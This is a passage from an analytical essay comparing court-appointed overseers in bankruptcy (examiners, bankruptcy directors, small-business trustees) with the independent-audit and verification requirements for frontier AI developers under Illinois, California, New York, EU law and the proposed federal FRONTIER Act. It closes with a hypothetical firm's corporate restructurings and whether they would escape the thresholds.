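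Judges lost the power to refuse an examiner but kept nearly every other power over the appointment. They set the scope, depth, length and cost of the investigation, and they can approve a reorganization plan without waiting for the report. Lubben points out that a judge can still defeat the purpose of requiring an examiner by setting a tiny budget.

### How often examiners appear, and on what budget

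In *Examining Success*, Lipson and Marotta assembled data on 1,225 cases and found examiners "exceedingly rare", even though the law should have made them mandatory in large cases. Judges' reluctance is part of the reason, but parties also seldom request examiners. A government lawyer told the Third Circuit that the U.S. Trustee filed fewer than ten motions for an examiner in fiscal 2022. When the lawyer for FTX's creditors' committee named three other large bankruptcies that had gone without an examiner, the appeals judges checked the dockets and found no sign that anyone had requested one under the $5 million rule.

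A duty that starts only on request depends on someone having a reason to ask. Managers seldom want to be investigated, and creditors bear the cost of the examiner and often prefer to rely on their own committee. That often leaves only the U.S. Trustee to ask, and like the SEC before 1978, it has no money at stake and must choose where to assign its limited staff.

Examiners have been more common in major scandals. Lipson, who argued the FTX appeal for a group of law professors, writes in Temple Law School's *Third Circuit Rules Examiner Mandatory in FTX Bankruptcy* that FTX would have been the first truly massive collapse caused by misconduct and of great public interest to go without an examiner. At the casino company Caesars, the judge approved a broader investigation than the company wanted, according to ION Analytics' *From FTX to Purdue*. In 2016 the examiner reported that deals directed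 by the company's private-equity owners could lead to damages of up to $5.1 billion.

Since the FTX ruling, disputes have shifted toward the scope and budget of examinations. FTX's own examiner, Robert Cleary, reported in 2024 that earlier investigations had not thoroughly explored the company's American exchange, which weakens the claim that an examiner would only repeat Ray's work. In November 2025 a Texas judge ordered an examiner for First Brands, an auto-parts supplier that accused its founder of raising at least $2.3 billion on invoices that did not exist. The Third Circuit's ruling doesn't bind courts in Texas, but the main parties had agreed to the appointment, its scope and a budget of at most $7 million. ION Analytics reported that the examiner for Spirit, an airline holding company in its second bankruptcy in a year, got $1.25 million and 45 days.

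The First Brands examiner later asked for $10 million. The judge refused in June 2026, citing the agreed limit, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brand Examiner Loses Bid for More Funds in Fraud Probe* (2026). A cap protects creditors, whose money the examiner is spending. But the parties to a case, including the company under investigation, can help set the cap before anyone knows how much there is to find, which can limit what the examiner is able to uncover.

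Parties may also have started threatening to request a mandatory examiner in order to win concessions. In *Did 'FTX' Start Trend of Using the Threat of an Examiner*, Curtin and McManus (2025) saw some signs of this but thought the full effect of the ruling was still unclear. FTX had warned of such abuse, but the appeals judges said it had offered no evidence. Some reformers would abolish examiners and have court-appointed "neutrals" do the occasional investigation. Lipson argues in *Bankruptcy Examiners and Governance in Chapter 11* that it may be too early for that.

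### Directors the company picks for itself

Ray's appointment at FTX shows how a company can supply its own overseer. He was a restructuring officer, a specialist who joins management to guide a company through bankruptcy. Such an officer may be willing to expose wrongdoing, as Ray was when he denounced FTX's former managers and sued Bankman-Fried, who had appointed him. But by then Bankman-Fried had lost control of the company and would have no more such appointments to make. An officer's incentives are different when the owner who appoints him is still in control and owns other companies that may fail.

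Nine West, a shoe company, was in that position in 2017. Creditors were likely to allege that its owner, the private-equity firm Sycamore Partners, had taken more than $1 billion from the company at their expense. The existing directors had a conflict of interest, so the board added two bankruptcy experts with no earlier ties to Sycamore or Nine West and put them in charge of the claims. The creditors objected that Sycamore was behind the appointments. The judge let the new directors take control of the litigation, and they settled for about $100 million.

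Ellias, Kamar and Kastiel (2022) tell this story in *The Rise of Bankruptcy Directors* and call such people "bankruptcy directors." The tactic comes from Delaware corporate law, under which courts defer to directors who have no stake in a disputed deal. *The Rise of Bankruptcy Directors and the Evolution of Corporate Governance* (Selbst 2026) explains how the tactic changes bankruptcy cases. When a conflicted board refuses to sue the owner, a judge has an obvious reason to let the creditors' committee do it. Once a new director has investigated and decided against suing, the committee has to show that the investigation was seriously inadequate, which is much harder.

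No court vets these directors when they join. The lawyers and bankers a bankrupt company hires must disclose their connections and satisfy a judge that they are disinterested, but Selbst notes that directors face no such requirement. A judge may look into a director's independence later if somebody questions it.

Ellias and colleagues measured how common the practice had become. They started with 770 companies that had more than $250 million of assets or liabilities and filed for Chapter 11 between 2004 and 2019. They kept the 454 that had given the court both a list of directors and a disclosure statement, which explains a plan to the creditors who vote on it. Of these, 78 presented at least one director as independent or disinterested. The share that did so rose from 3.7% in 2004 to 48.3% in 2019. In the 78 cases, these directors led the restructuring in 71%, investigated claims against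 insiders in 46%, and had joined before the filing in 84%.

The table gives some of the averages for companies with and without such directors.

| | With bankruptcy directors | Without | Statistically significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled by private equity | 45% | 30% | Yes |
| Any controlling shareholder | 62% | 41% | Yes |
| Publicly traded shares | 31% | 42% | No |
| Represented by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis | 32% | 16% | Yes |
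| Length of the case | 333 days | 362 days | No |
| Share of claims that unsecured creditors recovered | 28% | 37% | No |

The difference in recoveries is statistically significant only after adjusting for differences between cases. When Ellias and colleagues controlled for factors such as the ratio of debt to assets, the share of secured debt, private-equity ownership, industry and year, unsecured creditors recovered about 20% less in cases with a bankruptcy director.

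Fifteen of the directors had held 252 independent directorships between them, and one had sat on 96 boards. Shareholders usually appoint these directors, often on the advice of the company's bankruptcy lawyers. Two law firms represented nearly half of the bankrupt companies that had one of the fifteen on the board. Even a director with no past ties to the owner has a reason to please the owners and lawyers who may offer the next job. The study's term for this is "auditioning bias."

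### What the lower recoveries can show

Ellias and colleagues acknowledge that the 20% figure is a correlation. Companies may appoint bankruptcy directors when they expect an especially difficult case, with feuding creditors or trouble from regulators, which the data do not measure. These companies may also have been more deeply insolvent than their reported debts suggest. Or their owners may already have stripped out more value, in which case a director who then settled cheaply would share the blame.

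One of the study's less prominent results complicates its argument. If cheap settlements with owners caused the losses, recoveries should have been lowest where the directors had investigated claims against insiders, but those cases did no worse than others with bankruptcy directors. The study suggests that companies may have underreported such investigations, but the settlements remain only one possible explanation.

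Defenders of these directors, as Selbst sets out their case, do not rely on recoveries. They argue that directors have a duty to inform themselves and few have ever been through a bankruptcy, so a careful board would add people who have. Others say that these directors speed up the case and dispose of weak lawsuits. Ellias and colleagues looked for practical benefits and found no significant difference in the length of cases or the number of creditor objections, though they concede that they may have measured the wrong things. They add that judges can already dismiss weak lawsuits.

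The 2020 bankruptcy of the retailer Neiman Marcus provided evidence for both sides. The company had moved its valuable online business, MyTheresa, out of its creditors' reach, and it appointed two bankruptcy directors to handle the resulting claims against its owners. One of them, who had served on fifteen boards, could not answer questions in court about his own investigation and later resigned. The other negotiated a settlement worth $172 million, based on the creditors' committee's estimate of MyTheresa's value. The committee accepted it because the economy was fragile and the company needed to reorganize quickly, but its lawyer told the judge that the director had undercut the committee in private talks with the owners. Four months after Neiman left bankruptcy, the owners took MyTheresa public at $2.2 billion, more than twice the committee's estimate, although a sale process a year before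 the settlement had found no buyer willing to pay more than $500 million. The case also shows that judges sometimes scrutinize a bankruptcy director's work.

A possible defendant in a lawsuit helps choose the bankruptcy director who decides whether to bring it. This is a stronger reason not to treat bankruptcy directors like disinterested trustees than the recovery data, which alone would not justify a ban. Ellias and colleagues want judges to regard a bankruptcy director as independent only if an overwhelming majority of the creditors at risk supports the appointment. Miller replies that, so early in a case, nobody can be sure which creditors are at risk. He would make the company disclose the director's ties to insiders and then prove to the judge that the selection and the process were fair.

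### The small-business trustee

In 2019 Congress created subchapter V of Chapter 11, a separate procedure for small businesses. Every subchapter V case has a trustee, but management normally stays in control. The trustee helps the company negotiate a plan and advises the company, its creditors and the judge. The trustee carries out a full investigation only if the judge orders one.

In return, owners can keep the business without paying unsecured creditors in full, as long as the company commits its projected disposable income for at least three years. In an ordinary Chapter 11 case, creditors who voted against such a plan could usually block it under the absolute priority rule. Only the company may propose a plan, and it usually has no creditors' committee to pay for.

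Subchapter V is optional, but it made up about 44% of all Chapter 11 cases in a count from March 2024 that Lubben cites. The debt limit was then $7.5 million, a temporary increase from the pandemic. It fell back to about $3 million that June, so the share may have dropped since.

Subchapter V suggests that managers of small companies will accept a trustee who leaves them in charge when the procedure also offers benefits they want. But owners might choose it just as often if it had no trustee. Chapter X both imposed a stronger overseer and wiped out the shareholders of insolvent companies, and under both systems owners tended to choose the procedure that let them keep the company. Subchapter V's popularity is no evidence that its trustee protects creditors, because managers would also welcome an ineffective one.

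Because owners want to use subchapter V, its eligibility rules have to keep large companies out. The debt limit applies to the combined debts of affiliated companies in bankruptcy, so a larger business can't qualify by filing as several small ones. The rules also exclude companies that must file reports with the SEC, and those companies' affiliates.

### Lubben's new Chapter X

Lubben sees subchapter V as a sign that Congress has given up on a single chapter for every business, and he proposes dividing the rest of Chapter 11 too. A new Chapter X, with a trustee in every case, would be the default procedure for publicly traded companies. Large companies could instead use a procedure modeled on the British scheme of arrangement if they needed to restructure only their financial debts and would not affect employees, suppliers or small investors. Subchapter V would remain, as would something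 like the present Chapter 11 for mid-sized companies with ordinary debts.

His main argument is that judges have trouble learning what is behind the deals they are asked to approve. Large companies now often arrive in court with a plan they have already negotiated with favored creditors. If a few others object, the judge can't easily tell whether they have a real grievance or are holding out for more money. Creditors who expect the judge to approve the deal anyway see little point in paying for an objection, so the plan appears to have wider support. A trustee with no stake in the outcome could tell the judge what was going on.

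Lubben's trustee would have a smaller role than the 1938 trustee, though he does not quite settle how much smaller. He writes that something like the Canadian monitor, who observes and reports, would probably suffice. But he also suggests giving the trustee the board's powers, including authority to approve many transactions without a court order and to pursue or settle claims against former managers and owners. The company's officers would still run the business. The judge would choose the trustee from a list kept by the U.S. Trustee, and the trustee would take over the SEC's old task of commenting on whether the plan was fair.

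Miller gives the main objection to this proposal, although he was not writing about it. He thinks the mandatory trustees of 1938 "went too far". In his short account, cases languished because creditors had little power and trustees did not know the industry, and creditors recovered little, but he gives no figures for the recoveries. Leaving the officers in place would partly answer the point about expertise. It is harder to answer his point that creditors, whose money is at stake, can already ask for a trustee or an examiner and mostly choose not to. Lubben could reply that employees and small investors, who also lose when a reorganization goes badly, seldom have much say in that choice.

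A second procedure for large companies would also let lawyers choose between two procedures again. Lubben's scheme would be open to far fewer companies than Chapter XI was, but a company that managed to qualify could avoid the trustee, and judges would have to enforce the limits on eligibility.

The presumption for publicly traded companies may also miss many of the cases that worry Lubben most, in which a private-equity owner controls the company that might sue it. In the study by Ellias and colleagues, only 31% of the companies with bankruptcy directors had publicly traded shares. The new chapter would reach more of them if it also covered companies whose bonds trade publicly.

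## Which AI rules require an independent overseer, and what triggers them

The 1938 trustee requirement depended on the bankruptcy chapter a company filed under, while AI legislation applies based on how much computing power a company used to train a model, how much it earns and, in the newest proposal, how much it spends. As of December 2026, only one American law, the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires a developer to hire an independent overseer, and its first audits are more than a year away. New York and California regulate the same companies without requiring an audit. The European Union requires developers to evaluate their models but leaves the use of outside evaluators largely to a voluntary code. The FRONTIER Act would go furthest, but it is still a bill, and one of its two lead sponsors is rewriting it.

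### The Illinois audit

The engrossed bill, a version that the Illinois General Assembly printed before final passage, imposes the audit duty on a "large frontier developer." This is a developer above the 10^26 threshold that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. A laboratory above the threshold with $50 million in revenue therefore qualifies if its parent company has $10 billion in revenue from other businesses.

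Such a developer must retain an auditor every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with the act's section on frontier AI frameworks. A framework is the developer's written account of how it finds and limits catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The same section requires developers to publish a report with each new model and bars materially false statements about risk, so the auditor checks those duties too.

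The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied," explain any material deviations, and assess internal controls, including the authority of the senior staff responsible for the framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Either office may request the report, but the developer can also redact that copy to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The engrossed bill sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first published report may not appear until late 2028 or later.

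The maximum penalty for skipping the audit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Companies risked filing under Chapter XI partly because they had little to lose if the attempt failed, and the Illinois penalty alone may not deter a determined company either. Bad publicity from a lawsuit by the attorney general would probably be a stronger deterrent.

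### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as Illinois. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but they do not have to hire an auditor. Their frameworks must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and their model reports must disclose how much outside evaluators took part. A developer that made little use of outsiders could satisfy both requirements by saying so. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to retain an auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

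New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. The legislature amended it in 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. The amended act doesn't require an audit. It follows California's approach, in which the developer describes its use of third parties but need not retain one. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe Illinois, not New York, as the first state to require an independent audit. Some summaries of the New York act still list an audit requirement, probably because an early draft of the bill included an annual independent audit.

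A large developer that operates in all three states will publish much the same framework under each law, but only Illinois will require an outsider to check whether the developer follows it.

### The European duty and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk," but it does not require anyone outside the company to do the testing. The evaluations must use up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, regardless of the developer's revenue.

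Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. Signing is voluntary, and Meta decided in 2025 not to sign. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate that they comply with Article 55, while other companies must show compliance in another adequate way.

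The Code lets a signatory do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The second is when it looked early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the added uncertainty when it assesses the risk. The developer initially judges whether either exception applies, but it must explain its judgment to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The exception for a failed search seems reasonable while few evaluators exist, but a shortage could let companies skip much of the outside evaluation they promised without breaking the Code.

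Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under Article 92, the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, for example when the developer's information is insufficient. Those experts most closely resemble the court-appointed trustees and examiners of bankruptcy law, because a public authority selects them.

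### Two tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. Under that draft's single tier, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The bill they introduced in July has two tiers. It extends a basic audit to companies with much less revenue and requires licensed assessors only for the very largest.

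The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines a large frontier developer as one that, with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a very large developer, the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A company must meet both thresholds to enter a tier, and its status is recalculated on the first day of each month. Spending includes training, modification, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post on the bill, estimates that the top tier contains roughly five companies.

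The post also explains that the spending test matters because, under the June draft, a laboratory with plenty of investors' money and no sales could have trained frontier models without having to meet any requirements. Under the July bill, it would have to make basic safety disclosures and report incidents starting with its first frontier model, but it would not need an audit until its revenue passed $50 million.

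The federal and Illinois audits would cover overlapping but different groups of companies. A developer that earns $20 million a year and spends $400 million a year on AI would need the federal audit because its spending over three years is $1.2 billion, but its revenue is far below the Illinois threshold. A company that earns $600 million a year and spends $300 million a year on AI would need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill, because its three-year spending is only $900 million. Both examples assume the company has a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

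The Commerce Department could raise all of these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The bill would require it to consider advances in efficiency, but these usually let a developer build a more dangerous model with less computing power, which would be a reason to lower the computing threshold.

The federal bill would require large developers to retain an auditor within a year of enactment and annually after that. Much of its wording matches the Illinois act, including the rules on payment and the developer's right to restrict note-taking, but auditors under the federal bill could also see records and systems and speak to staff. The federal penalties are also much higher, at up to $1 million per violation. Each day counts as a new violation, so a developer that went a year without an audit could owe up to $365 million.

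Very large developers would need both this audit and an independent verification organization (IVO). Their duty to retain an IVO would begin a year after the department first licensed one with room for a client. The licensing rules would be due within 180 days of enactment, but the bill sets no deadline for issuing a license. If no acceptable organization applied, the duty would never begin. If the bill became law in March 2027 and the department issued the first such license that December, very large developers could wait until December 2028 to hire their IVOs.

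### Following a framework and having a good one

Under the House bill, a large developer's auditor checks only whether the company followed its own framework, while an IVO judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. Suppose a framework commits a developer to testing each model's ability to help make a biological weapon and to withholding any model that scores above 80. If the company releases a model that scores 70, the auditor confirms that the company ran the test and respected the limit. The IVO asks whether the test measures real danger and whether a model that scores 70 is already too dangerous to release.

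Compliance audits are easier to carry out consistently because the auditor compares conduct with a written text. They also expose companies that ignore their published promises. But a company audited only for compliance has a reason to promise little, since a vague framework is harder to violate than a strict one. A company could follow a poor policy perfectly and pass, and the low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave published safety policies suggest that this is a practical concern.

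The U.S. House of Representatives bill has the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for every large developer's framework and review them each year. The Illinois act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, but mostly lets the developer decide how strict to be on each. Both require a developer that materially changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days, so it can't quietly loosen its rules before an audit.

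The bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. It does not prescribe a calculation, but under a simple one, a model with $40 billion of expected benefits and a 1-in-200 chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $10 billion. If the chance were 1 in 40, the expected loss would be $50 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can measure such chances precisely, and two competent assessors could easily differ by that much. The standard could also allow a larger risk for a very profitable model, even if most of the benefit went to its owner and customers while the risk fell on everyone else.

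Each IVO would propose its own tests and methods when it applied for a license, and the department would have to find every element of its plan adequate. This would allow the requirements to change as the technology does. But two licensed IVOs could hold developers to different standards, and developers could choose which IVO to use.

The IVO would have to report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it will respond to recommended corrections, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether the response is adequate. If new information undermined an earlier favorable finding, the IVO would have to report that within seven days. The department could also order an extra assessment at any time, including to check another assessment's findings. Developers could impose only reasonable, narrowly tailored security measures on an IVO, and the IVO would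 have to record any material limits on what it could see.

An IVO could not make a developer accept its advice. The bill penalizes a developer for failing to retain an IVO, give it access or answer its report, but not directly for rejecting a correction it recommends. The department's regulations must cover when corrective action is mandatory, so a developer's freedom to reject corrections would depend largely on those regulations.

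### Tests of independence

The federal audit rules use the same short independence test as the Illinois act, which bans financial interests and fees tied to the result. The auditor must disclose how it handles conflicts of interest and any conflicts that people working on the audit have. Disclosure is weaker than disqualification because someone with a conflict can still work on the audit if the report mentions it.

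Chapter X was much stricter, barring a company's former officers, employees and lawyers for two years. Neither AI text has a waiting period for former employees, so an engineer could leave a developer in March, sell any shares, and audit it in June. The texts also don't define "financial interest". An audit fee can't count, since both allow one, but it is unclear whether a large consulting contract with the same developer would. But few people understand frontier models well, and many of them have worked for a developer, so a two-year ban might leave too few auditors. A ban on auditing one's own recent work would exclude fewer people and still address the most obvious conflict.

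The independence rules for IVOs are more ambitious. An applicant must show that it is independent of the whole AI industry, not just its client, and the department must revoke its license if it loses that independence. An IVO must also report its funding sources, check its staff and leadership for conflicts of interest, and certify in each assessment that it has none. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent in practice.

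With only about five companies in the top tier, that standard may be hard to meet. If developers pay the fees, as seems likely, an IVO with two clients would lose roughly half its income from this work if one left, so it would depend on the industry for survival even if it was formally independent. The bill counters this mainly through the IVO's license. The department must revoke it if models that the IVO verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had pointed out the failure and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. This gives an IVO a strong reason to put problems in writing.

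But if the department had licensed only two or three IVOs, it might hesitate to close one. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill shields a licensed IVO from liability for catastrophes unless a victim can prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is probably necessary, since few organizations would agree to do an assessment that could make them liable for a billion-dollar disaster. Still, the shield would leave the quality of IVOs mostly up to one federal office.

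### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with or without a warning from an IVO. This power would cover every frontier developer, including those too small to need an audit. No IVO would monitor these smaller companies, so the department would have to learn of the danger from incident reports or its own inquiries.

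A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but may skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. Courts could not intervene at this stage except on constitutional claims. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary must make a new finding for each renewal. The developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations up to 10 years in prison. The orders also bind affiliates and successors.

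The bill would also bar any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Preemption and the November revision

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would end the only binding audit requirement in the United States before its own audit requirement took effect. Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, incident reporting, or outside audits and verification. The sponsors intend this clause to cover existing laws, although the word "new" could suggest otherwise. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which Trahan's office issued in July, lists the California, New York and Illinois acts as examples of what the clause targets.

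If Congress passed that version in March 2027, the Illinois audit due in January 2028 would never begin, and the federal one could start as late as March 2028, two months later. More importantly, companies with more than $500 million of annual revenue but less than $1 billion of AI spending over three years would no longer face any required audit. States could still set rules for their own purchases of AI systems, so Illinois might be able to require an audit from developers that want to sell to the state.

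Supporters of preemption argue that one national rule costs less to follow than many state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster AI adoption, based on the group's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't show what duplicate safety audits would cost a handful of developers. Those costs exist, but Illinois can already reduce them by accepting an equivalent federal audit.

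On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption," meaning that federal law would displace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. As of November 29, there was no full text. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lau and colleagues add that the revised bill would require audits and disclosures when a developer has AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, a practice called recursive self-improvement. This requirement could depend on what a developer does and not only on its size, but the details are not yet known.

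Under a federal floor, someone would have to decide whether the Illinois audit is more protective than the federal one. The Illinois audit would reach some companies that the federal audit misses and check compliance with more duties, but the federal audit would give the auditor wider access and carry much higher penalties. A court might keep parts of the Illinois act if it compares individual provisions, or all or none of it if it compares the two schemes as a whole. The wording of the revised bill could settle this.

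The bill has made little progress since the U.S. House of Representatives sent it to two committees on July 23. In September, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will expire and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). President Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry and encourages it to police itself (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

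Other proposals are less developed. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would also set minimum federal standards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would instead build oversight into the legal structure of AI companies. Every AI company would need a public charter to operate, with a public-interest advocate on its board and an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that her outline does not define "AI company" or explain how its restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures.

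### The rules side by side

The table leaves out California and New York, which require no independent overseer. The FRONTIER Act columns follow the bill as introduced in July.

| | Illinois act | EU AI Act and Code | FRONTIER Act: large developers | FRONTIER Act: very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Evaluation is a legal duty; the promise to use outsiders is voluntary | Bill | Bill |
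| Start | January 2028 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | One year after enactment | One year after Commerce first licenses an available IVO |
| Trigger | 10^26 operations, and over $500 million revenue in the last calendar year | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations, and over 36 months more than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending | 10^26 operations, and over 36 months more than $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending |
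| Counts affiliates | Yes | Not in the computing test | Yes | Yes |
| Overseer's task | Check compliance with the act's framework section each year | Test models for systemic risks, with two exceptions | Check compliance with the developer's own framework each year | Assess whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, at least every six months |
| Who chooses | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs |
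| Who pays | Developer, whatever the result | Not specified | Developer, whatever the result | Not specified |
| Access | Necessary materials | Enough for the tests | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | The same, with unredacted materials |
| Who gets the report | Public and state, with redactions | AI Office | Public, Commerce and attorneys general, with redactions | Commerce and developer in full; public with redactions |
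| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, for breaching the act | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

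## Whether a change of structure takes an AI developer outside these rules

A developer can't escape the Illinois act or the FRONTIER Act by filing under a different chapter, the way companies escaped Chapter X. It could still try to change which company trains the model, which company earns the revenue, or when the counting starts. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls such conduct "avoision" if it obeys the letter of a law, defeats the law's purpose and makes economic sense for the company. The paper studied the EU's AI Act and found few documented cases, so it relied mostly on examples from other fields.

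Larch, a hypothetical corporation, earned $3 billion last year. Over the past 36 months, it earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI development. Its newest model took 3 × 10^26 computing operations to train: 2 × 10^26 in the original run and 1 × 10^26 in later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Larch will need an auditor in Illinois from 2028. The federal bill, as introduced in July, would require it to have both an auditor and an IVO.

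No court has interpreted either text, and no developer has yet been required to undergo an audit. The conclusions about Larch are therefore predictions based only on the wording of the texts.

### Changing the corporate form

Larch could become a public benefit corporation, a limited liability company or a nonprofit, but none of these changes would take it outside these rules. The Illinois General Assembly ends its list of covered persons with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert," so only government bodies seem to fall outside it. The U.S. House of Representatives bill covers any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce." It doesn't define "entity," but a nonprofit that buys computing power and offers a model to the public almost certainly qualifies.

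Becoming a nonprofit could bring a developer closer to the thresholds. Money that investors pay for new shares is not revenue, but American nonprofits ordinarily record donations as revenue. A laboratory with no sales that raised $600 million in a year would stay under the $500 million threshold in Illinois if the money came from selling shares. It would probably cross the threshold if the money came from donations, although neither text defines "gross revenues."

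### Separating research from sales under one owner

Suppose Larch moves its training into one company, Larch Research, and its customers into another, Larch Sales, so that Research has no revenue of its own. The move fails in Illinois because a developer's affiliates include any company "under common control with" it, "directly or indirectly." Research would therefore have to count all of Sales' revenue.

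The split might still narrow what the auditor examines, since a framework only has to cover the large developer's own frontier models. If Sales owned the finished model and ran it for customers, Research could argue that its framework, and so its audit, stopped applying once it handed over the model. Illinois could reply that the two companies are a "group of persons acting in concert" and therefore a single developer. The act doesn't define that phrase, but two companies following one owner's plan fit it about as clearly as any could.

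The federal definition is stranger because it omits the usual words "directly or indirectly." It covers an entity that "Controls another entity through an intermediary," or that is "through such intermediary" under the other entity's control or under common control with it. On a literal reading, it covers a company's grandparent but not its parent.

| Relationship to Larch Research | Illinois act | FRONTIER Act, read literally |
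|---|---|---|
| Company that owns it directly | Affiliate | Not an affiliate |
| Company that owns it through a holding company | Affiliate | Affiliate |
| Sister company with the same direct parent | Affiliate | Affiliate only if the shared parent counts as an "intermediary" |
| Investor with a small stake and no special rights | Probably not an affiliate | Probably not an affiliate |

Larch could try to use the gap by making Research a direct subsidiary of Sales. Sales would have to fund Research with capital, because fees would count as Research's own revenue. On the literal reading, Research would then have no revenue, however much it spent, and would need neither an auditor nor an IVO. If Larch placed a holding company between the two, all of Sales' revenue would count again.

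A court would probably reject that result. The rule is meant to add up a group's revenue, but the literal reading would miss the most common kind of group, a parent and its direct subsidiary, while covering the same group if another company sat between them. In ordinary speech, a company's direct subsidiary is its affiliate. The summary from Trahan's office describes the tiers as "measured with affiliates" and mentions no exception for direct owners. The bill has other drafting slips. For example, its definition of a frontier developer refers to a "subsection (l)" that the definitions section doesn't contain.

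Larch's lawyers would still have an argument. Courts usually follow a statutory definition even if it departs from ordinary speech, and they may hesitate to broaden one when the penalty is up to $1 million a day. The same three clauses also appear in the June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), and the sponsors kept them when they rewrote the tiers, so the wording wasn't a last-minute mistake.

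The July wording comes from a text dated the day before the bill was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) links to the official print of the introduced bill, which would take precedence if its definition differs.

### Separating research from sales under different owners

Larch could instead give up common ownership. The outcome would then depend on the meaning of "control", which neither text defines. Federal securities rules define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, a contract or other means, and a court would probably start with that definition. Other laws use fixed percentages. The Bankruptcy Code treats the holder of 20% of a company's voting shares as its affiliate, while a parent generally needs 80% of a subsidiary to include it in a joint federal tax return.

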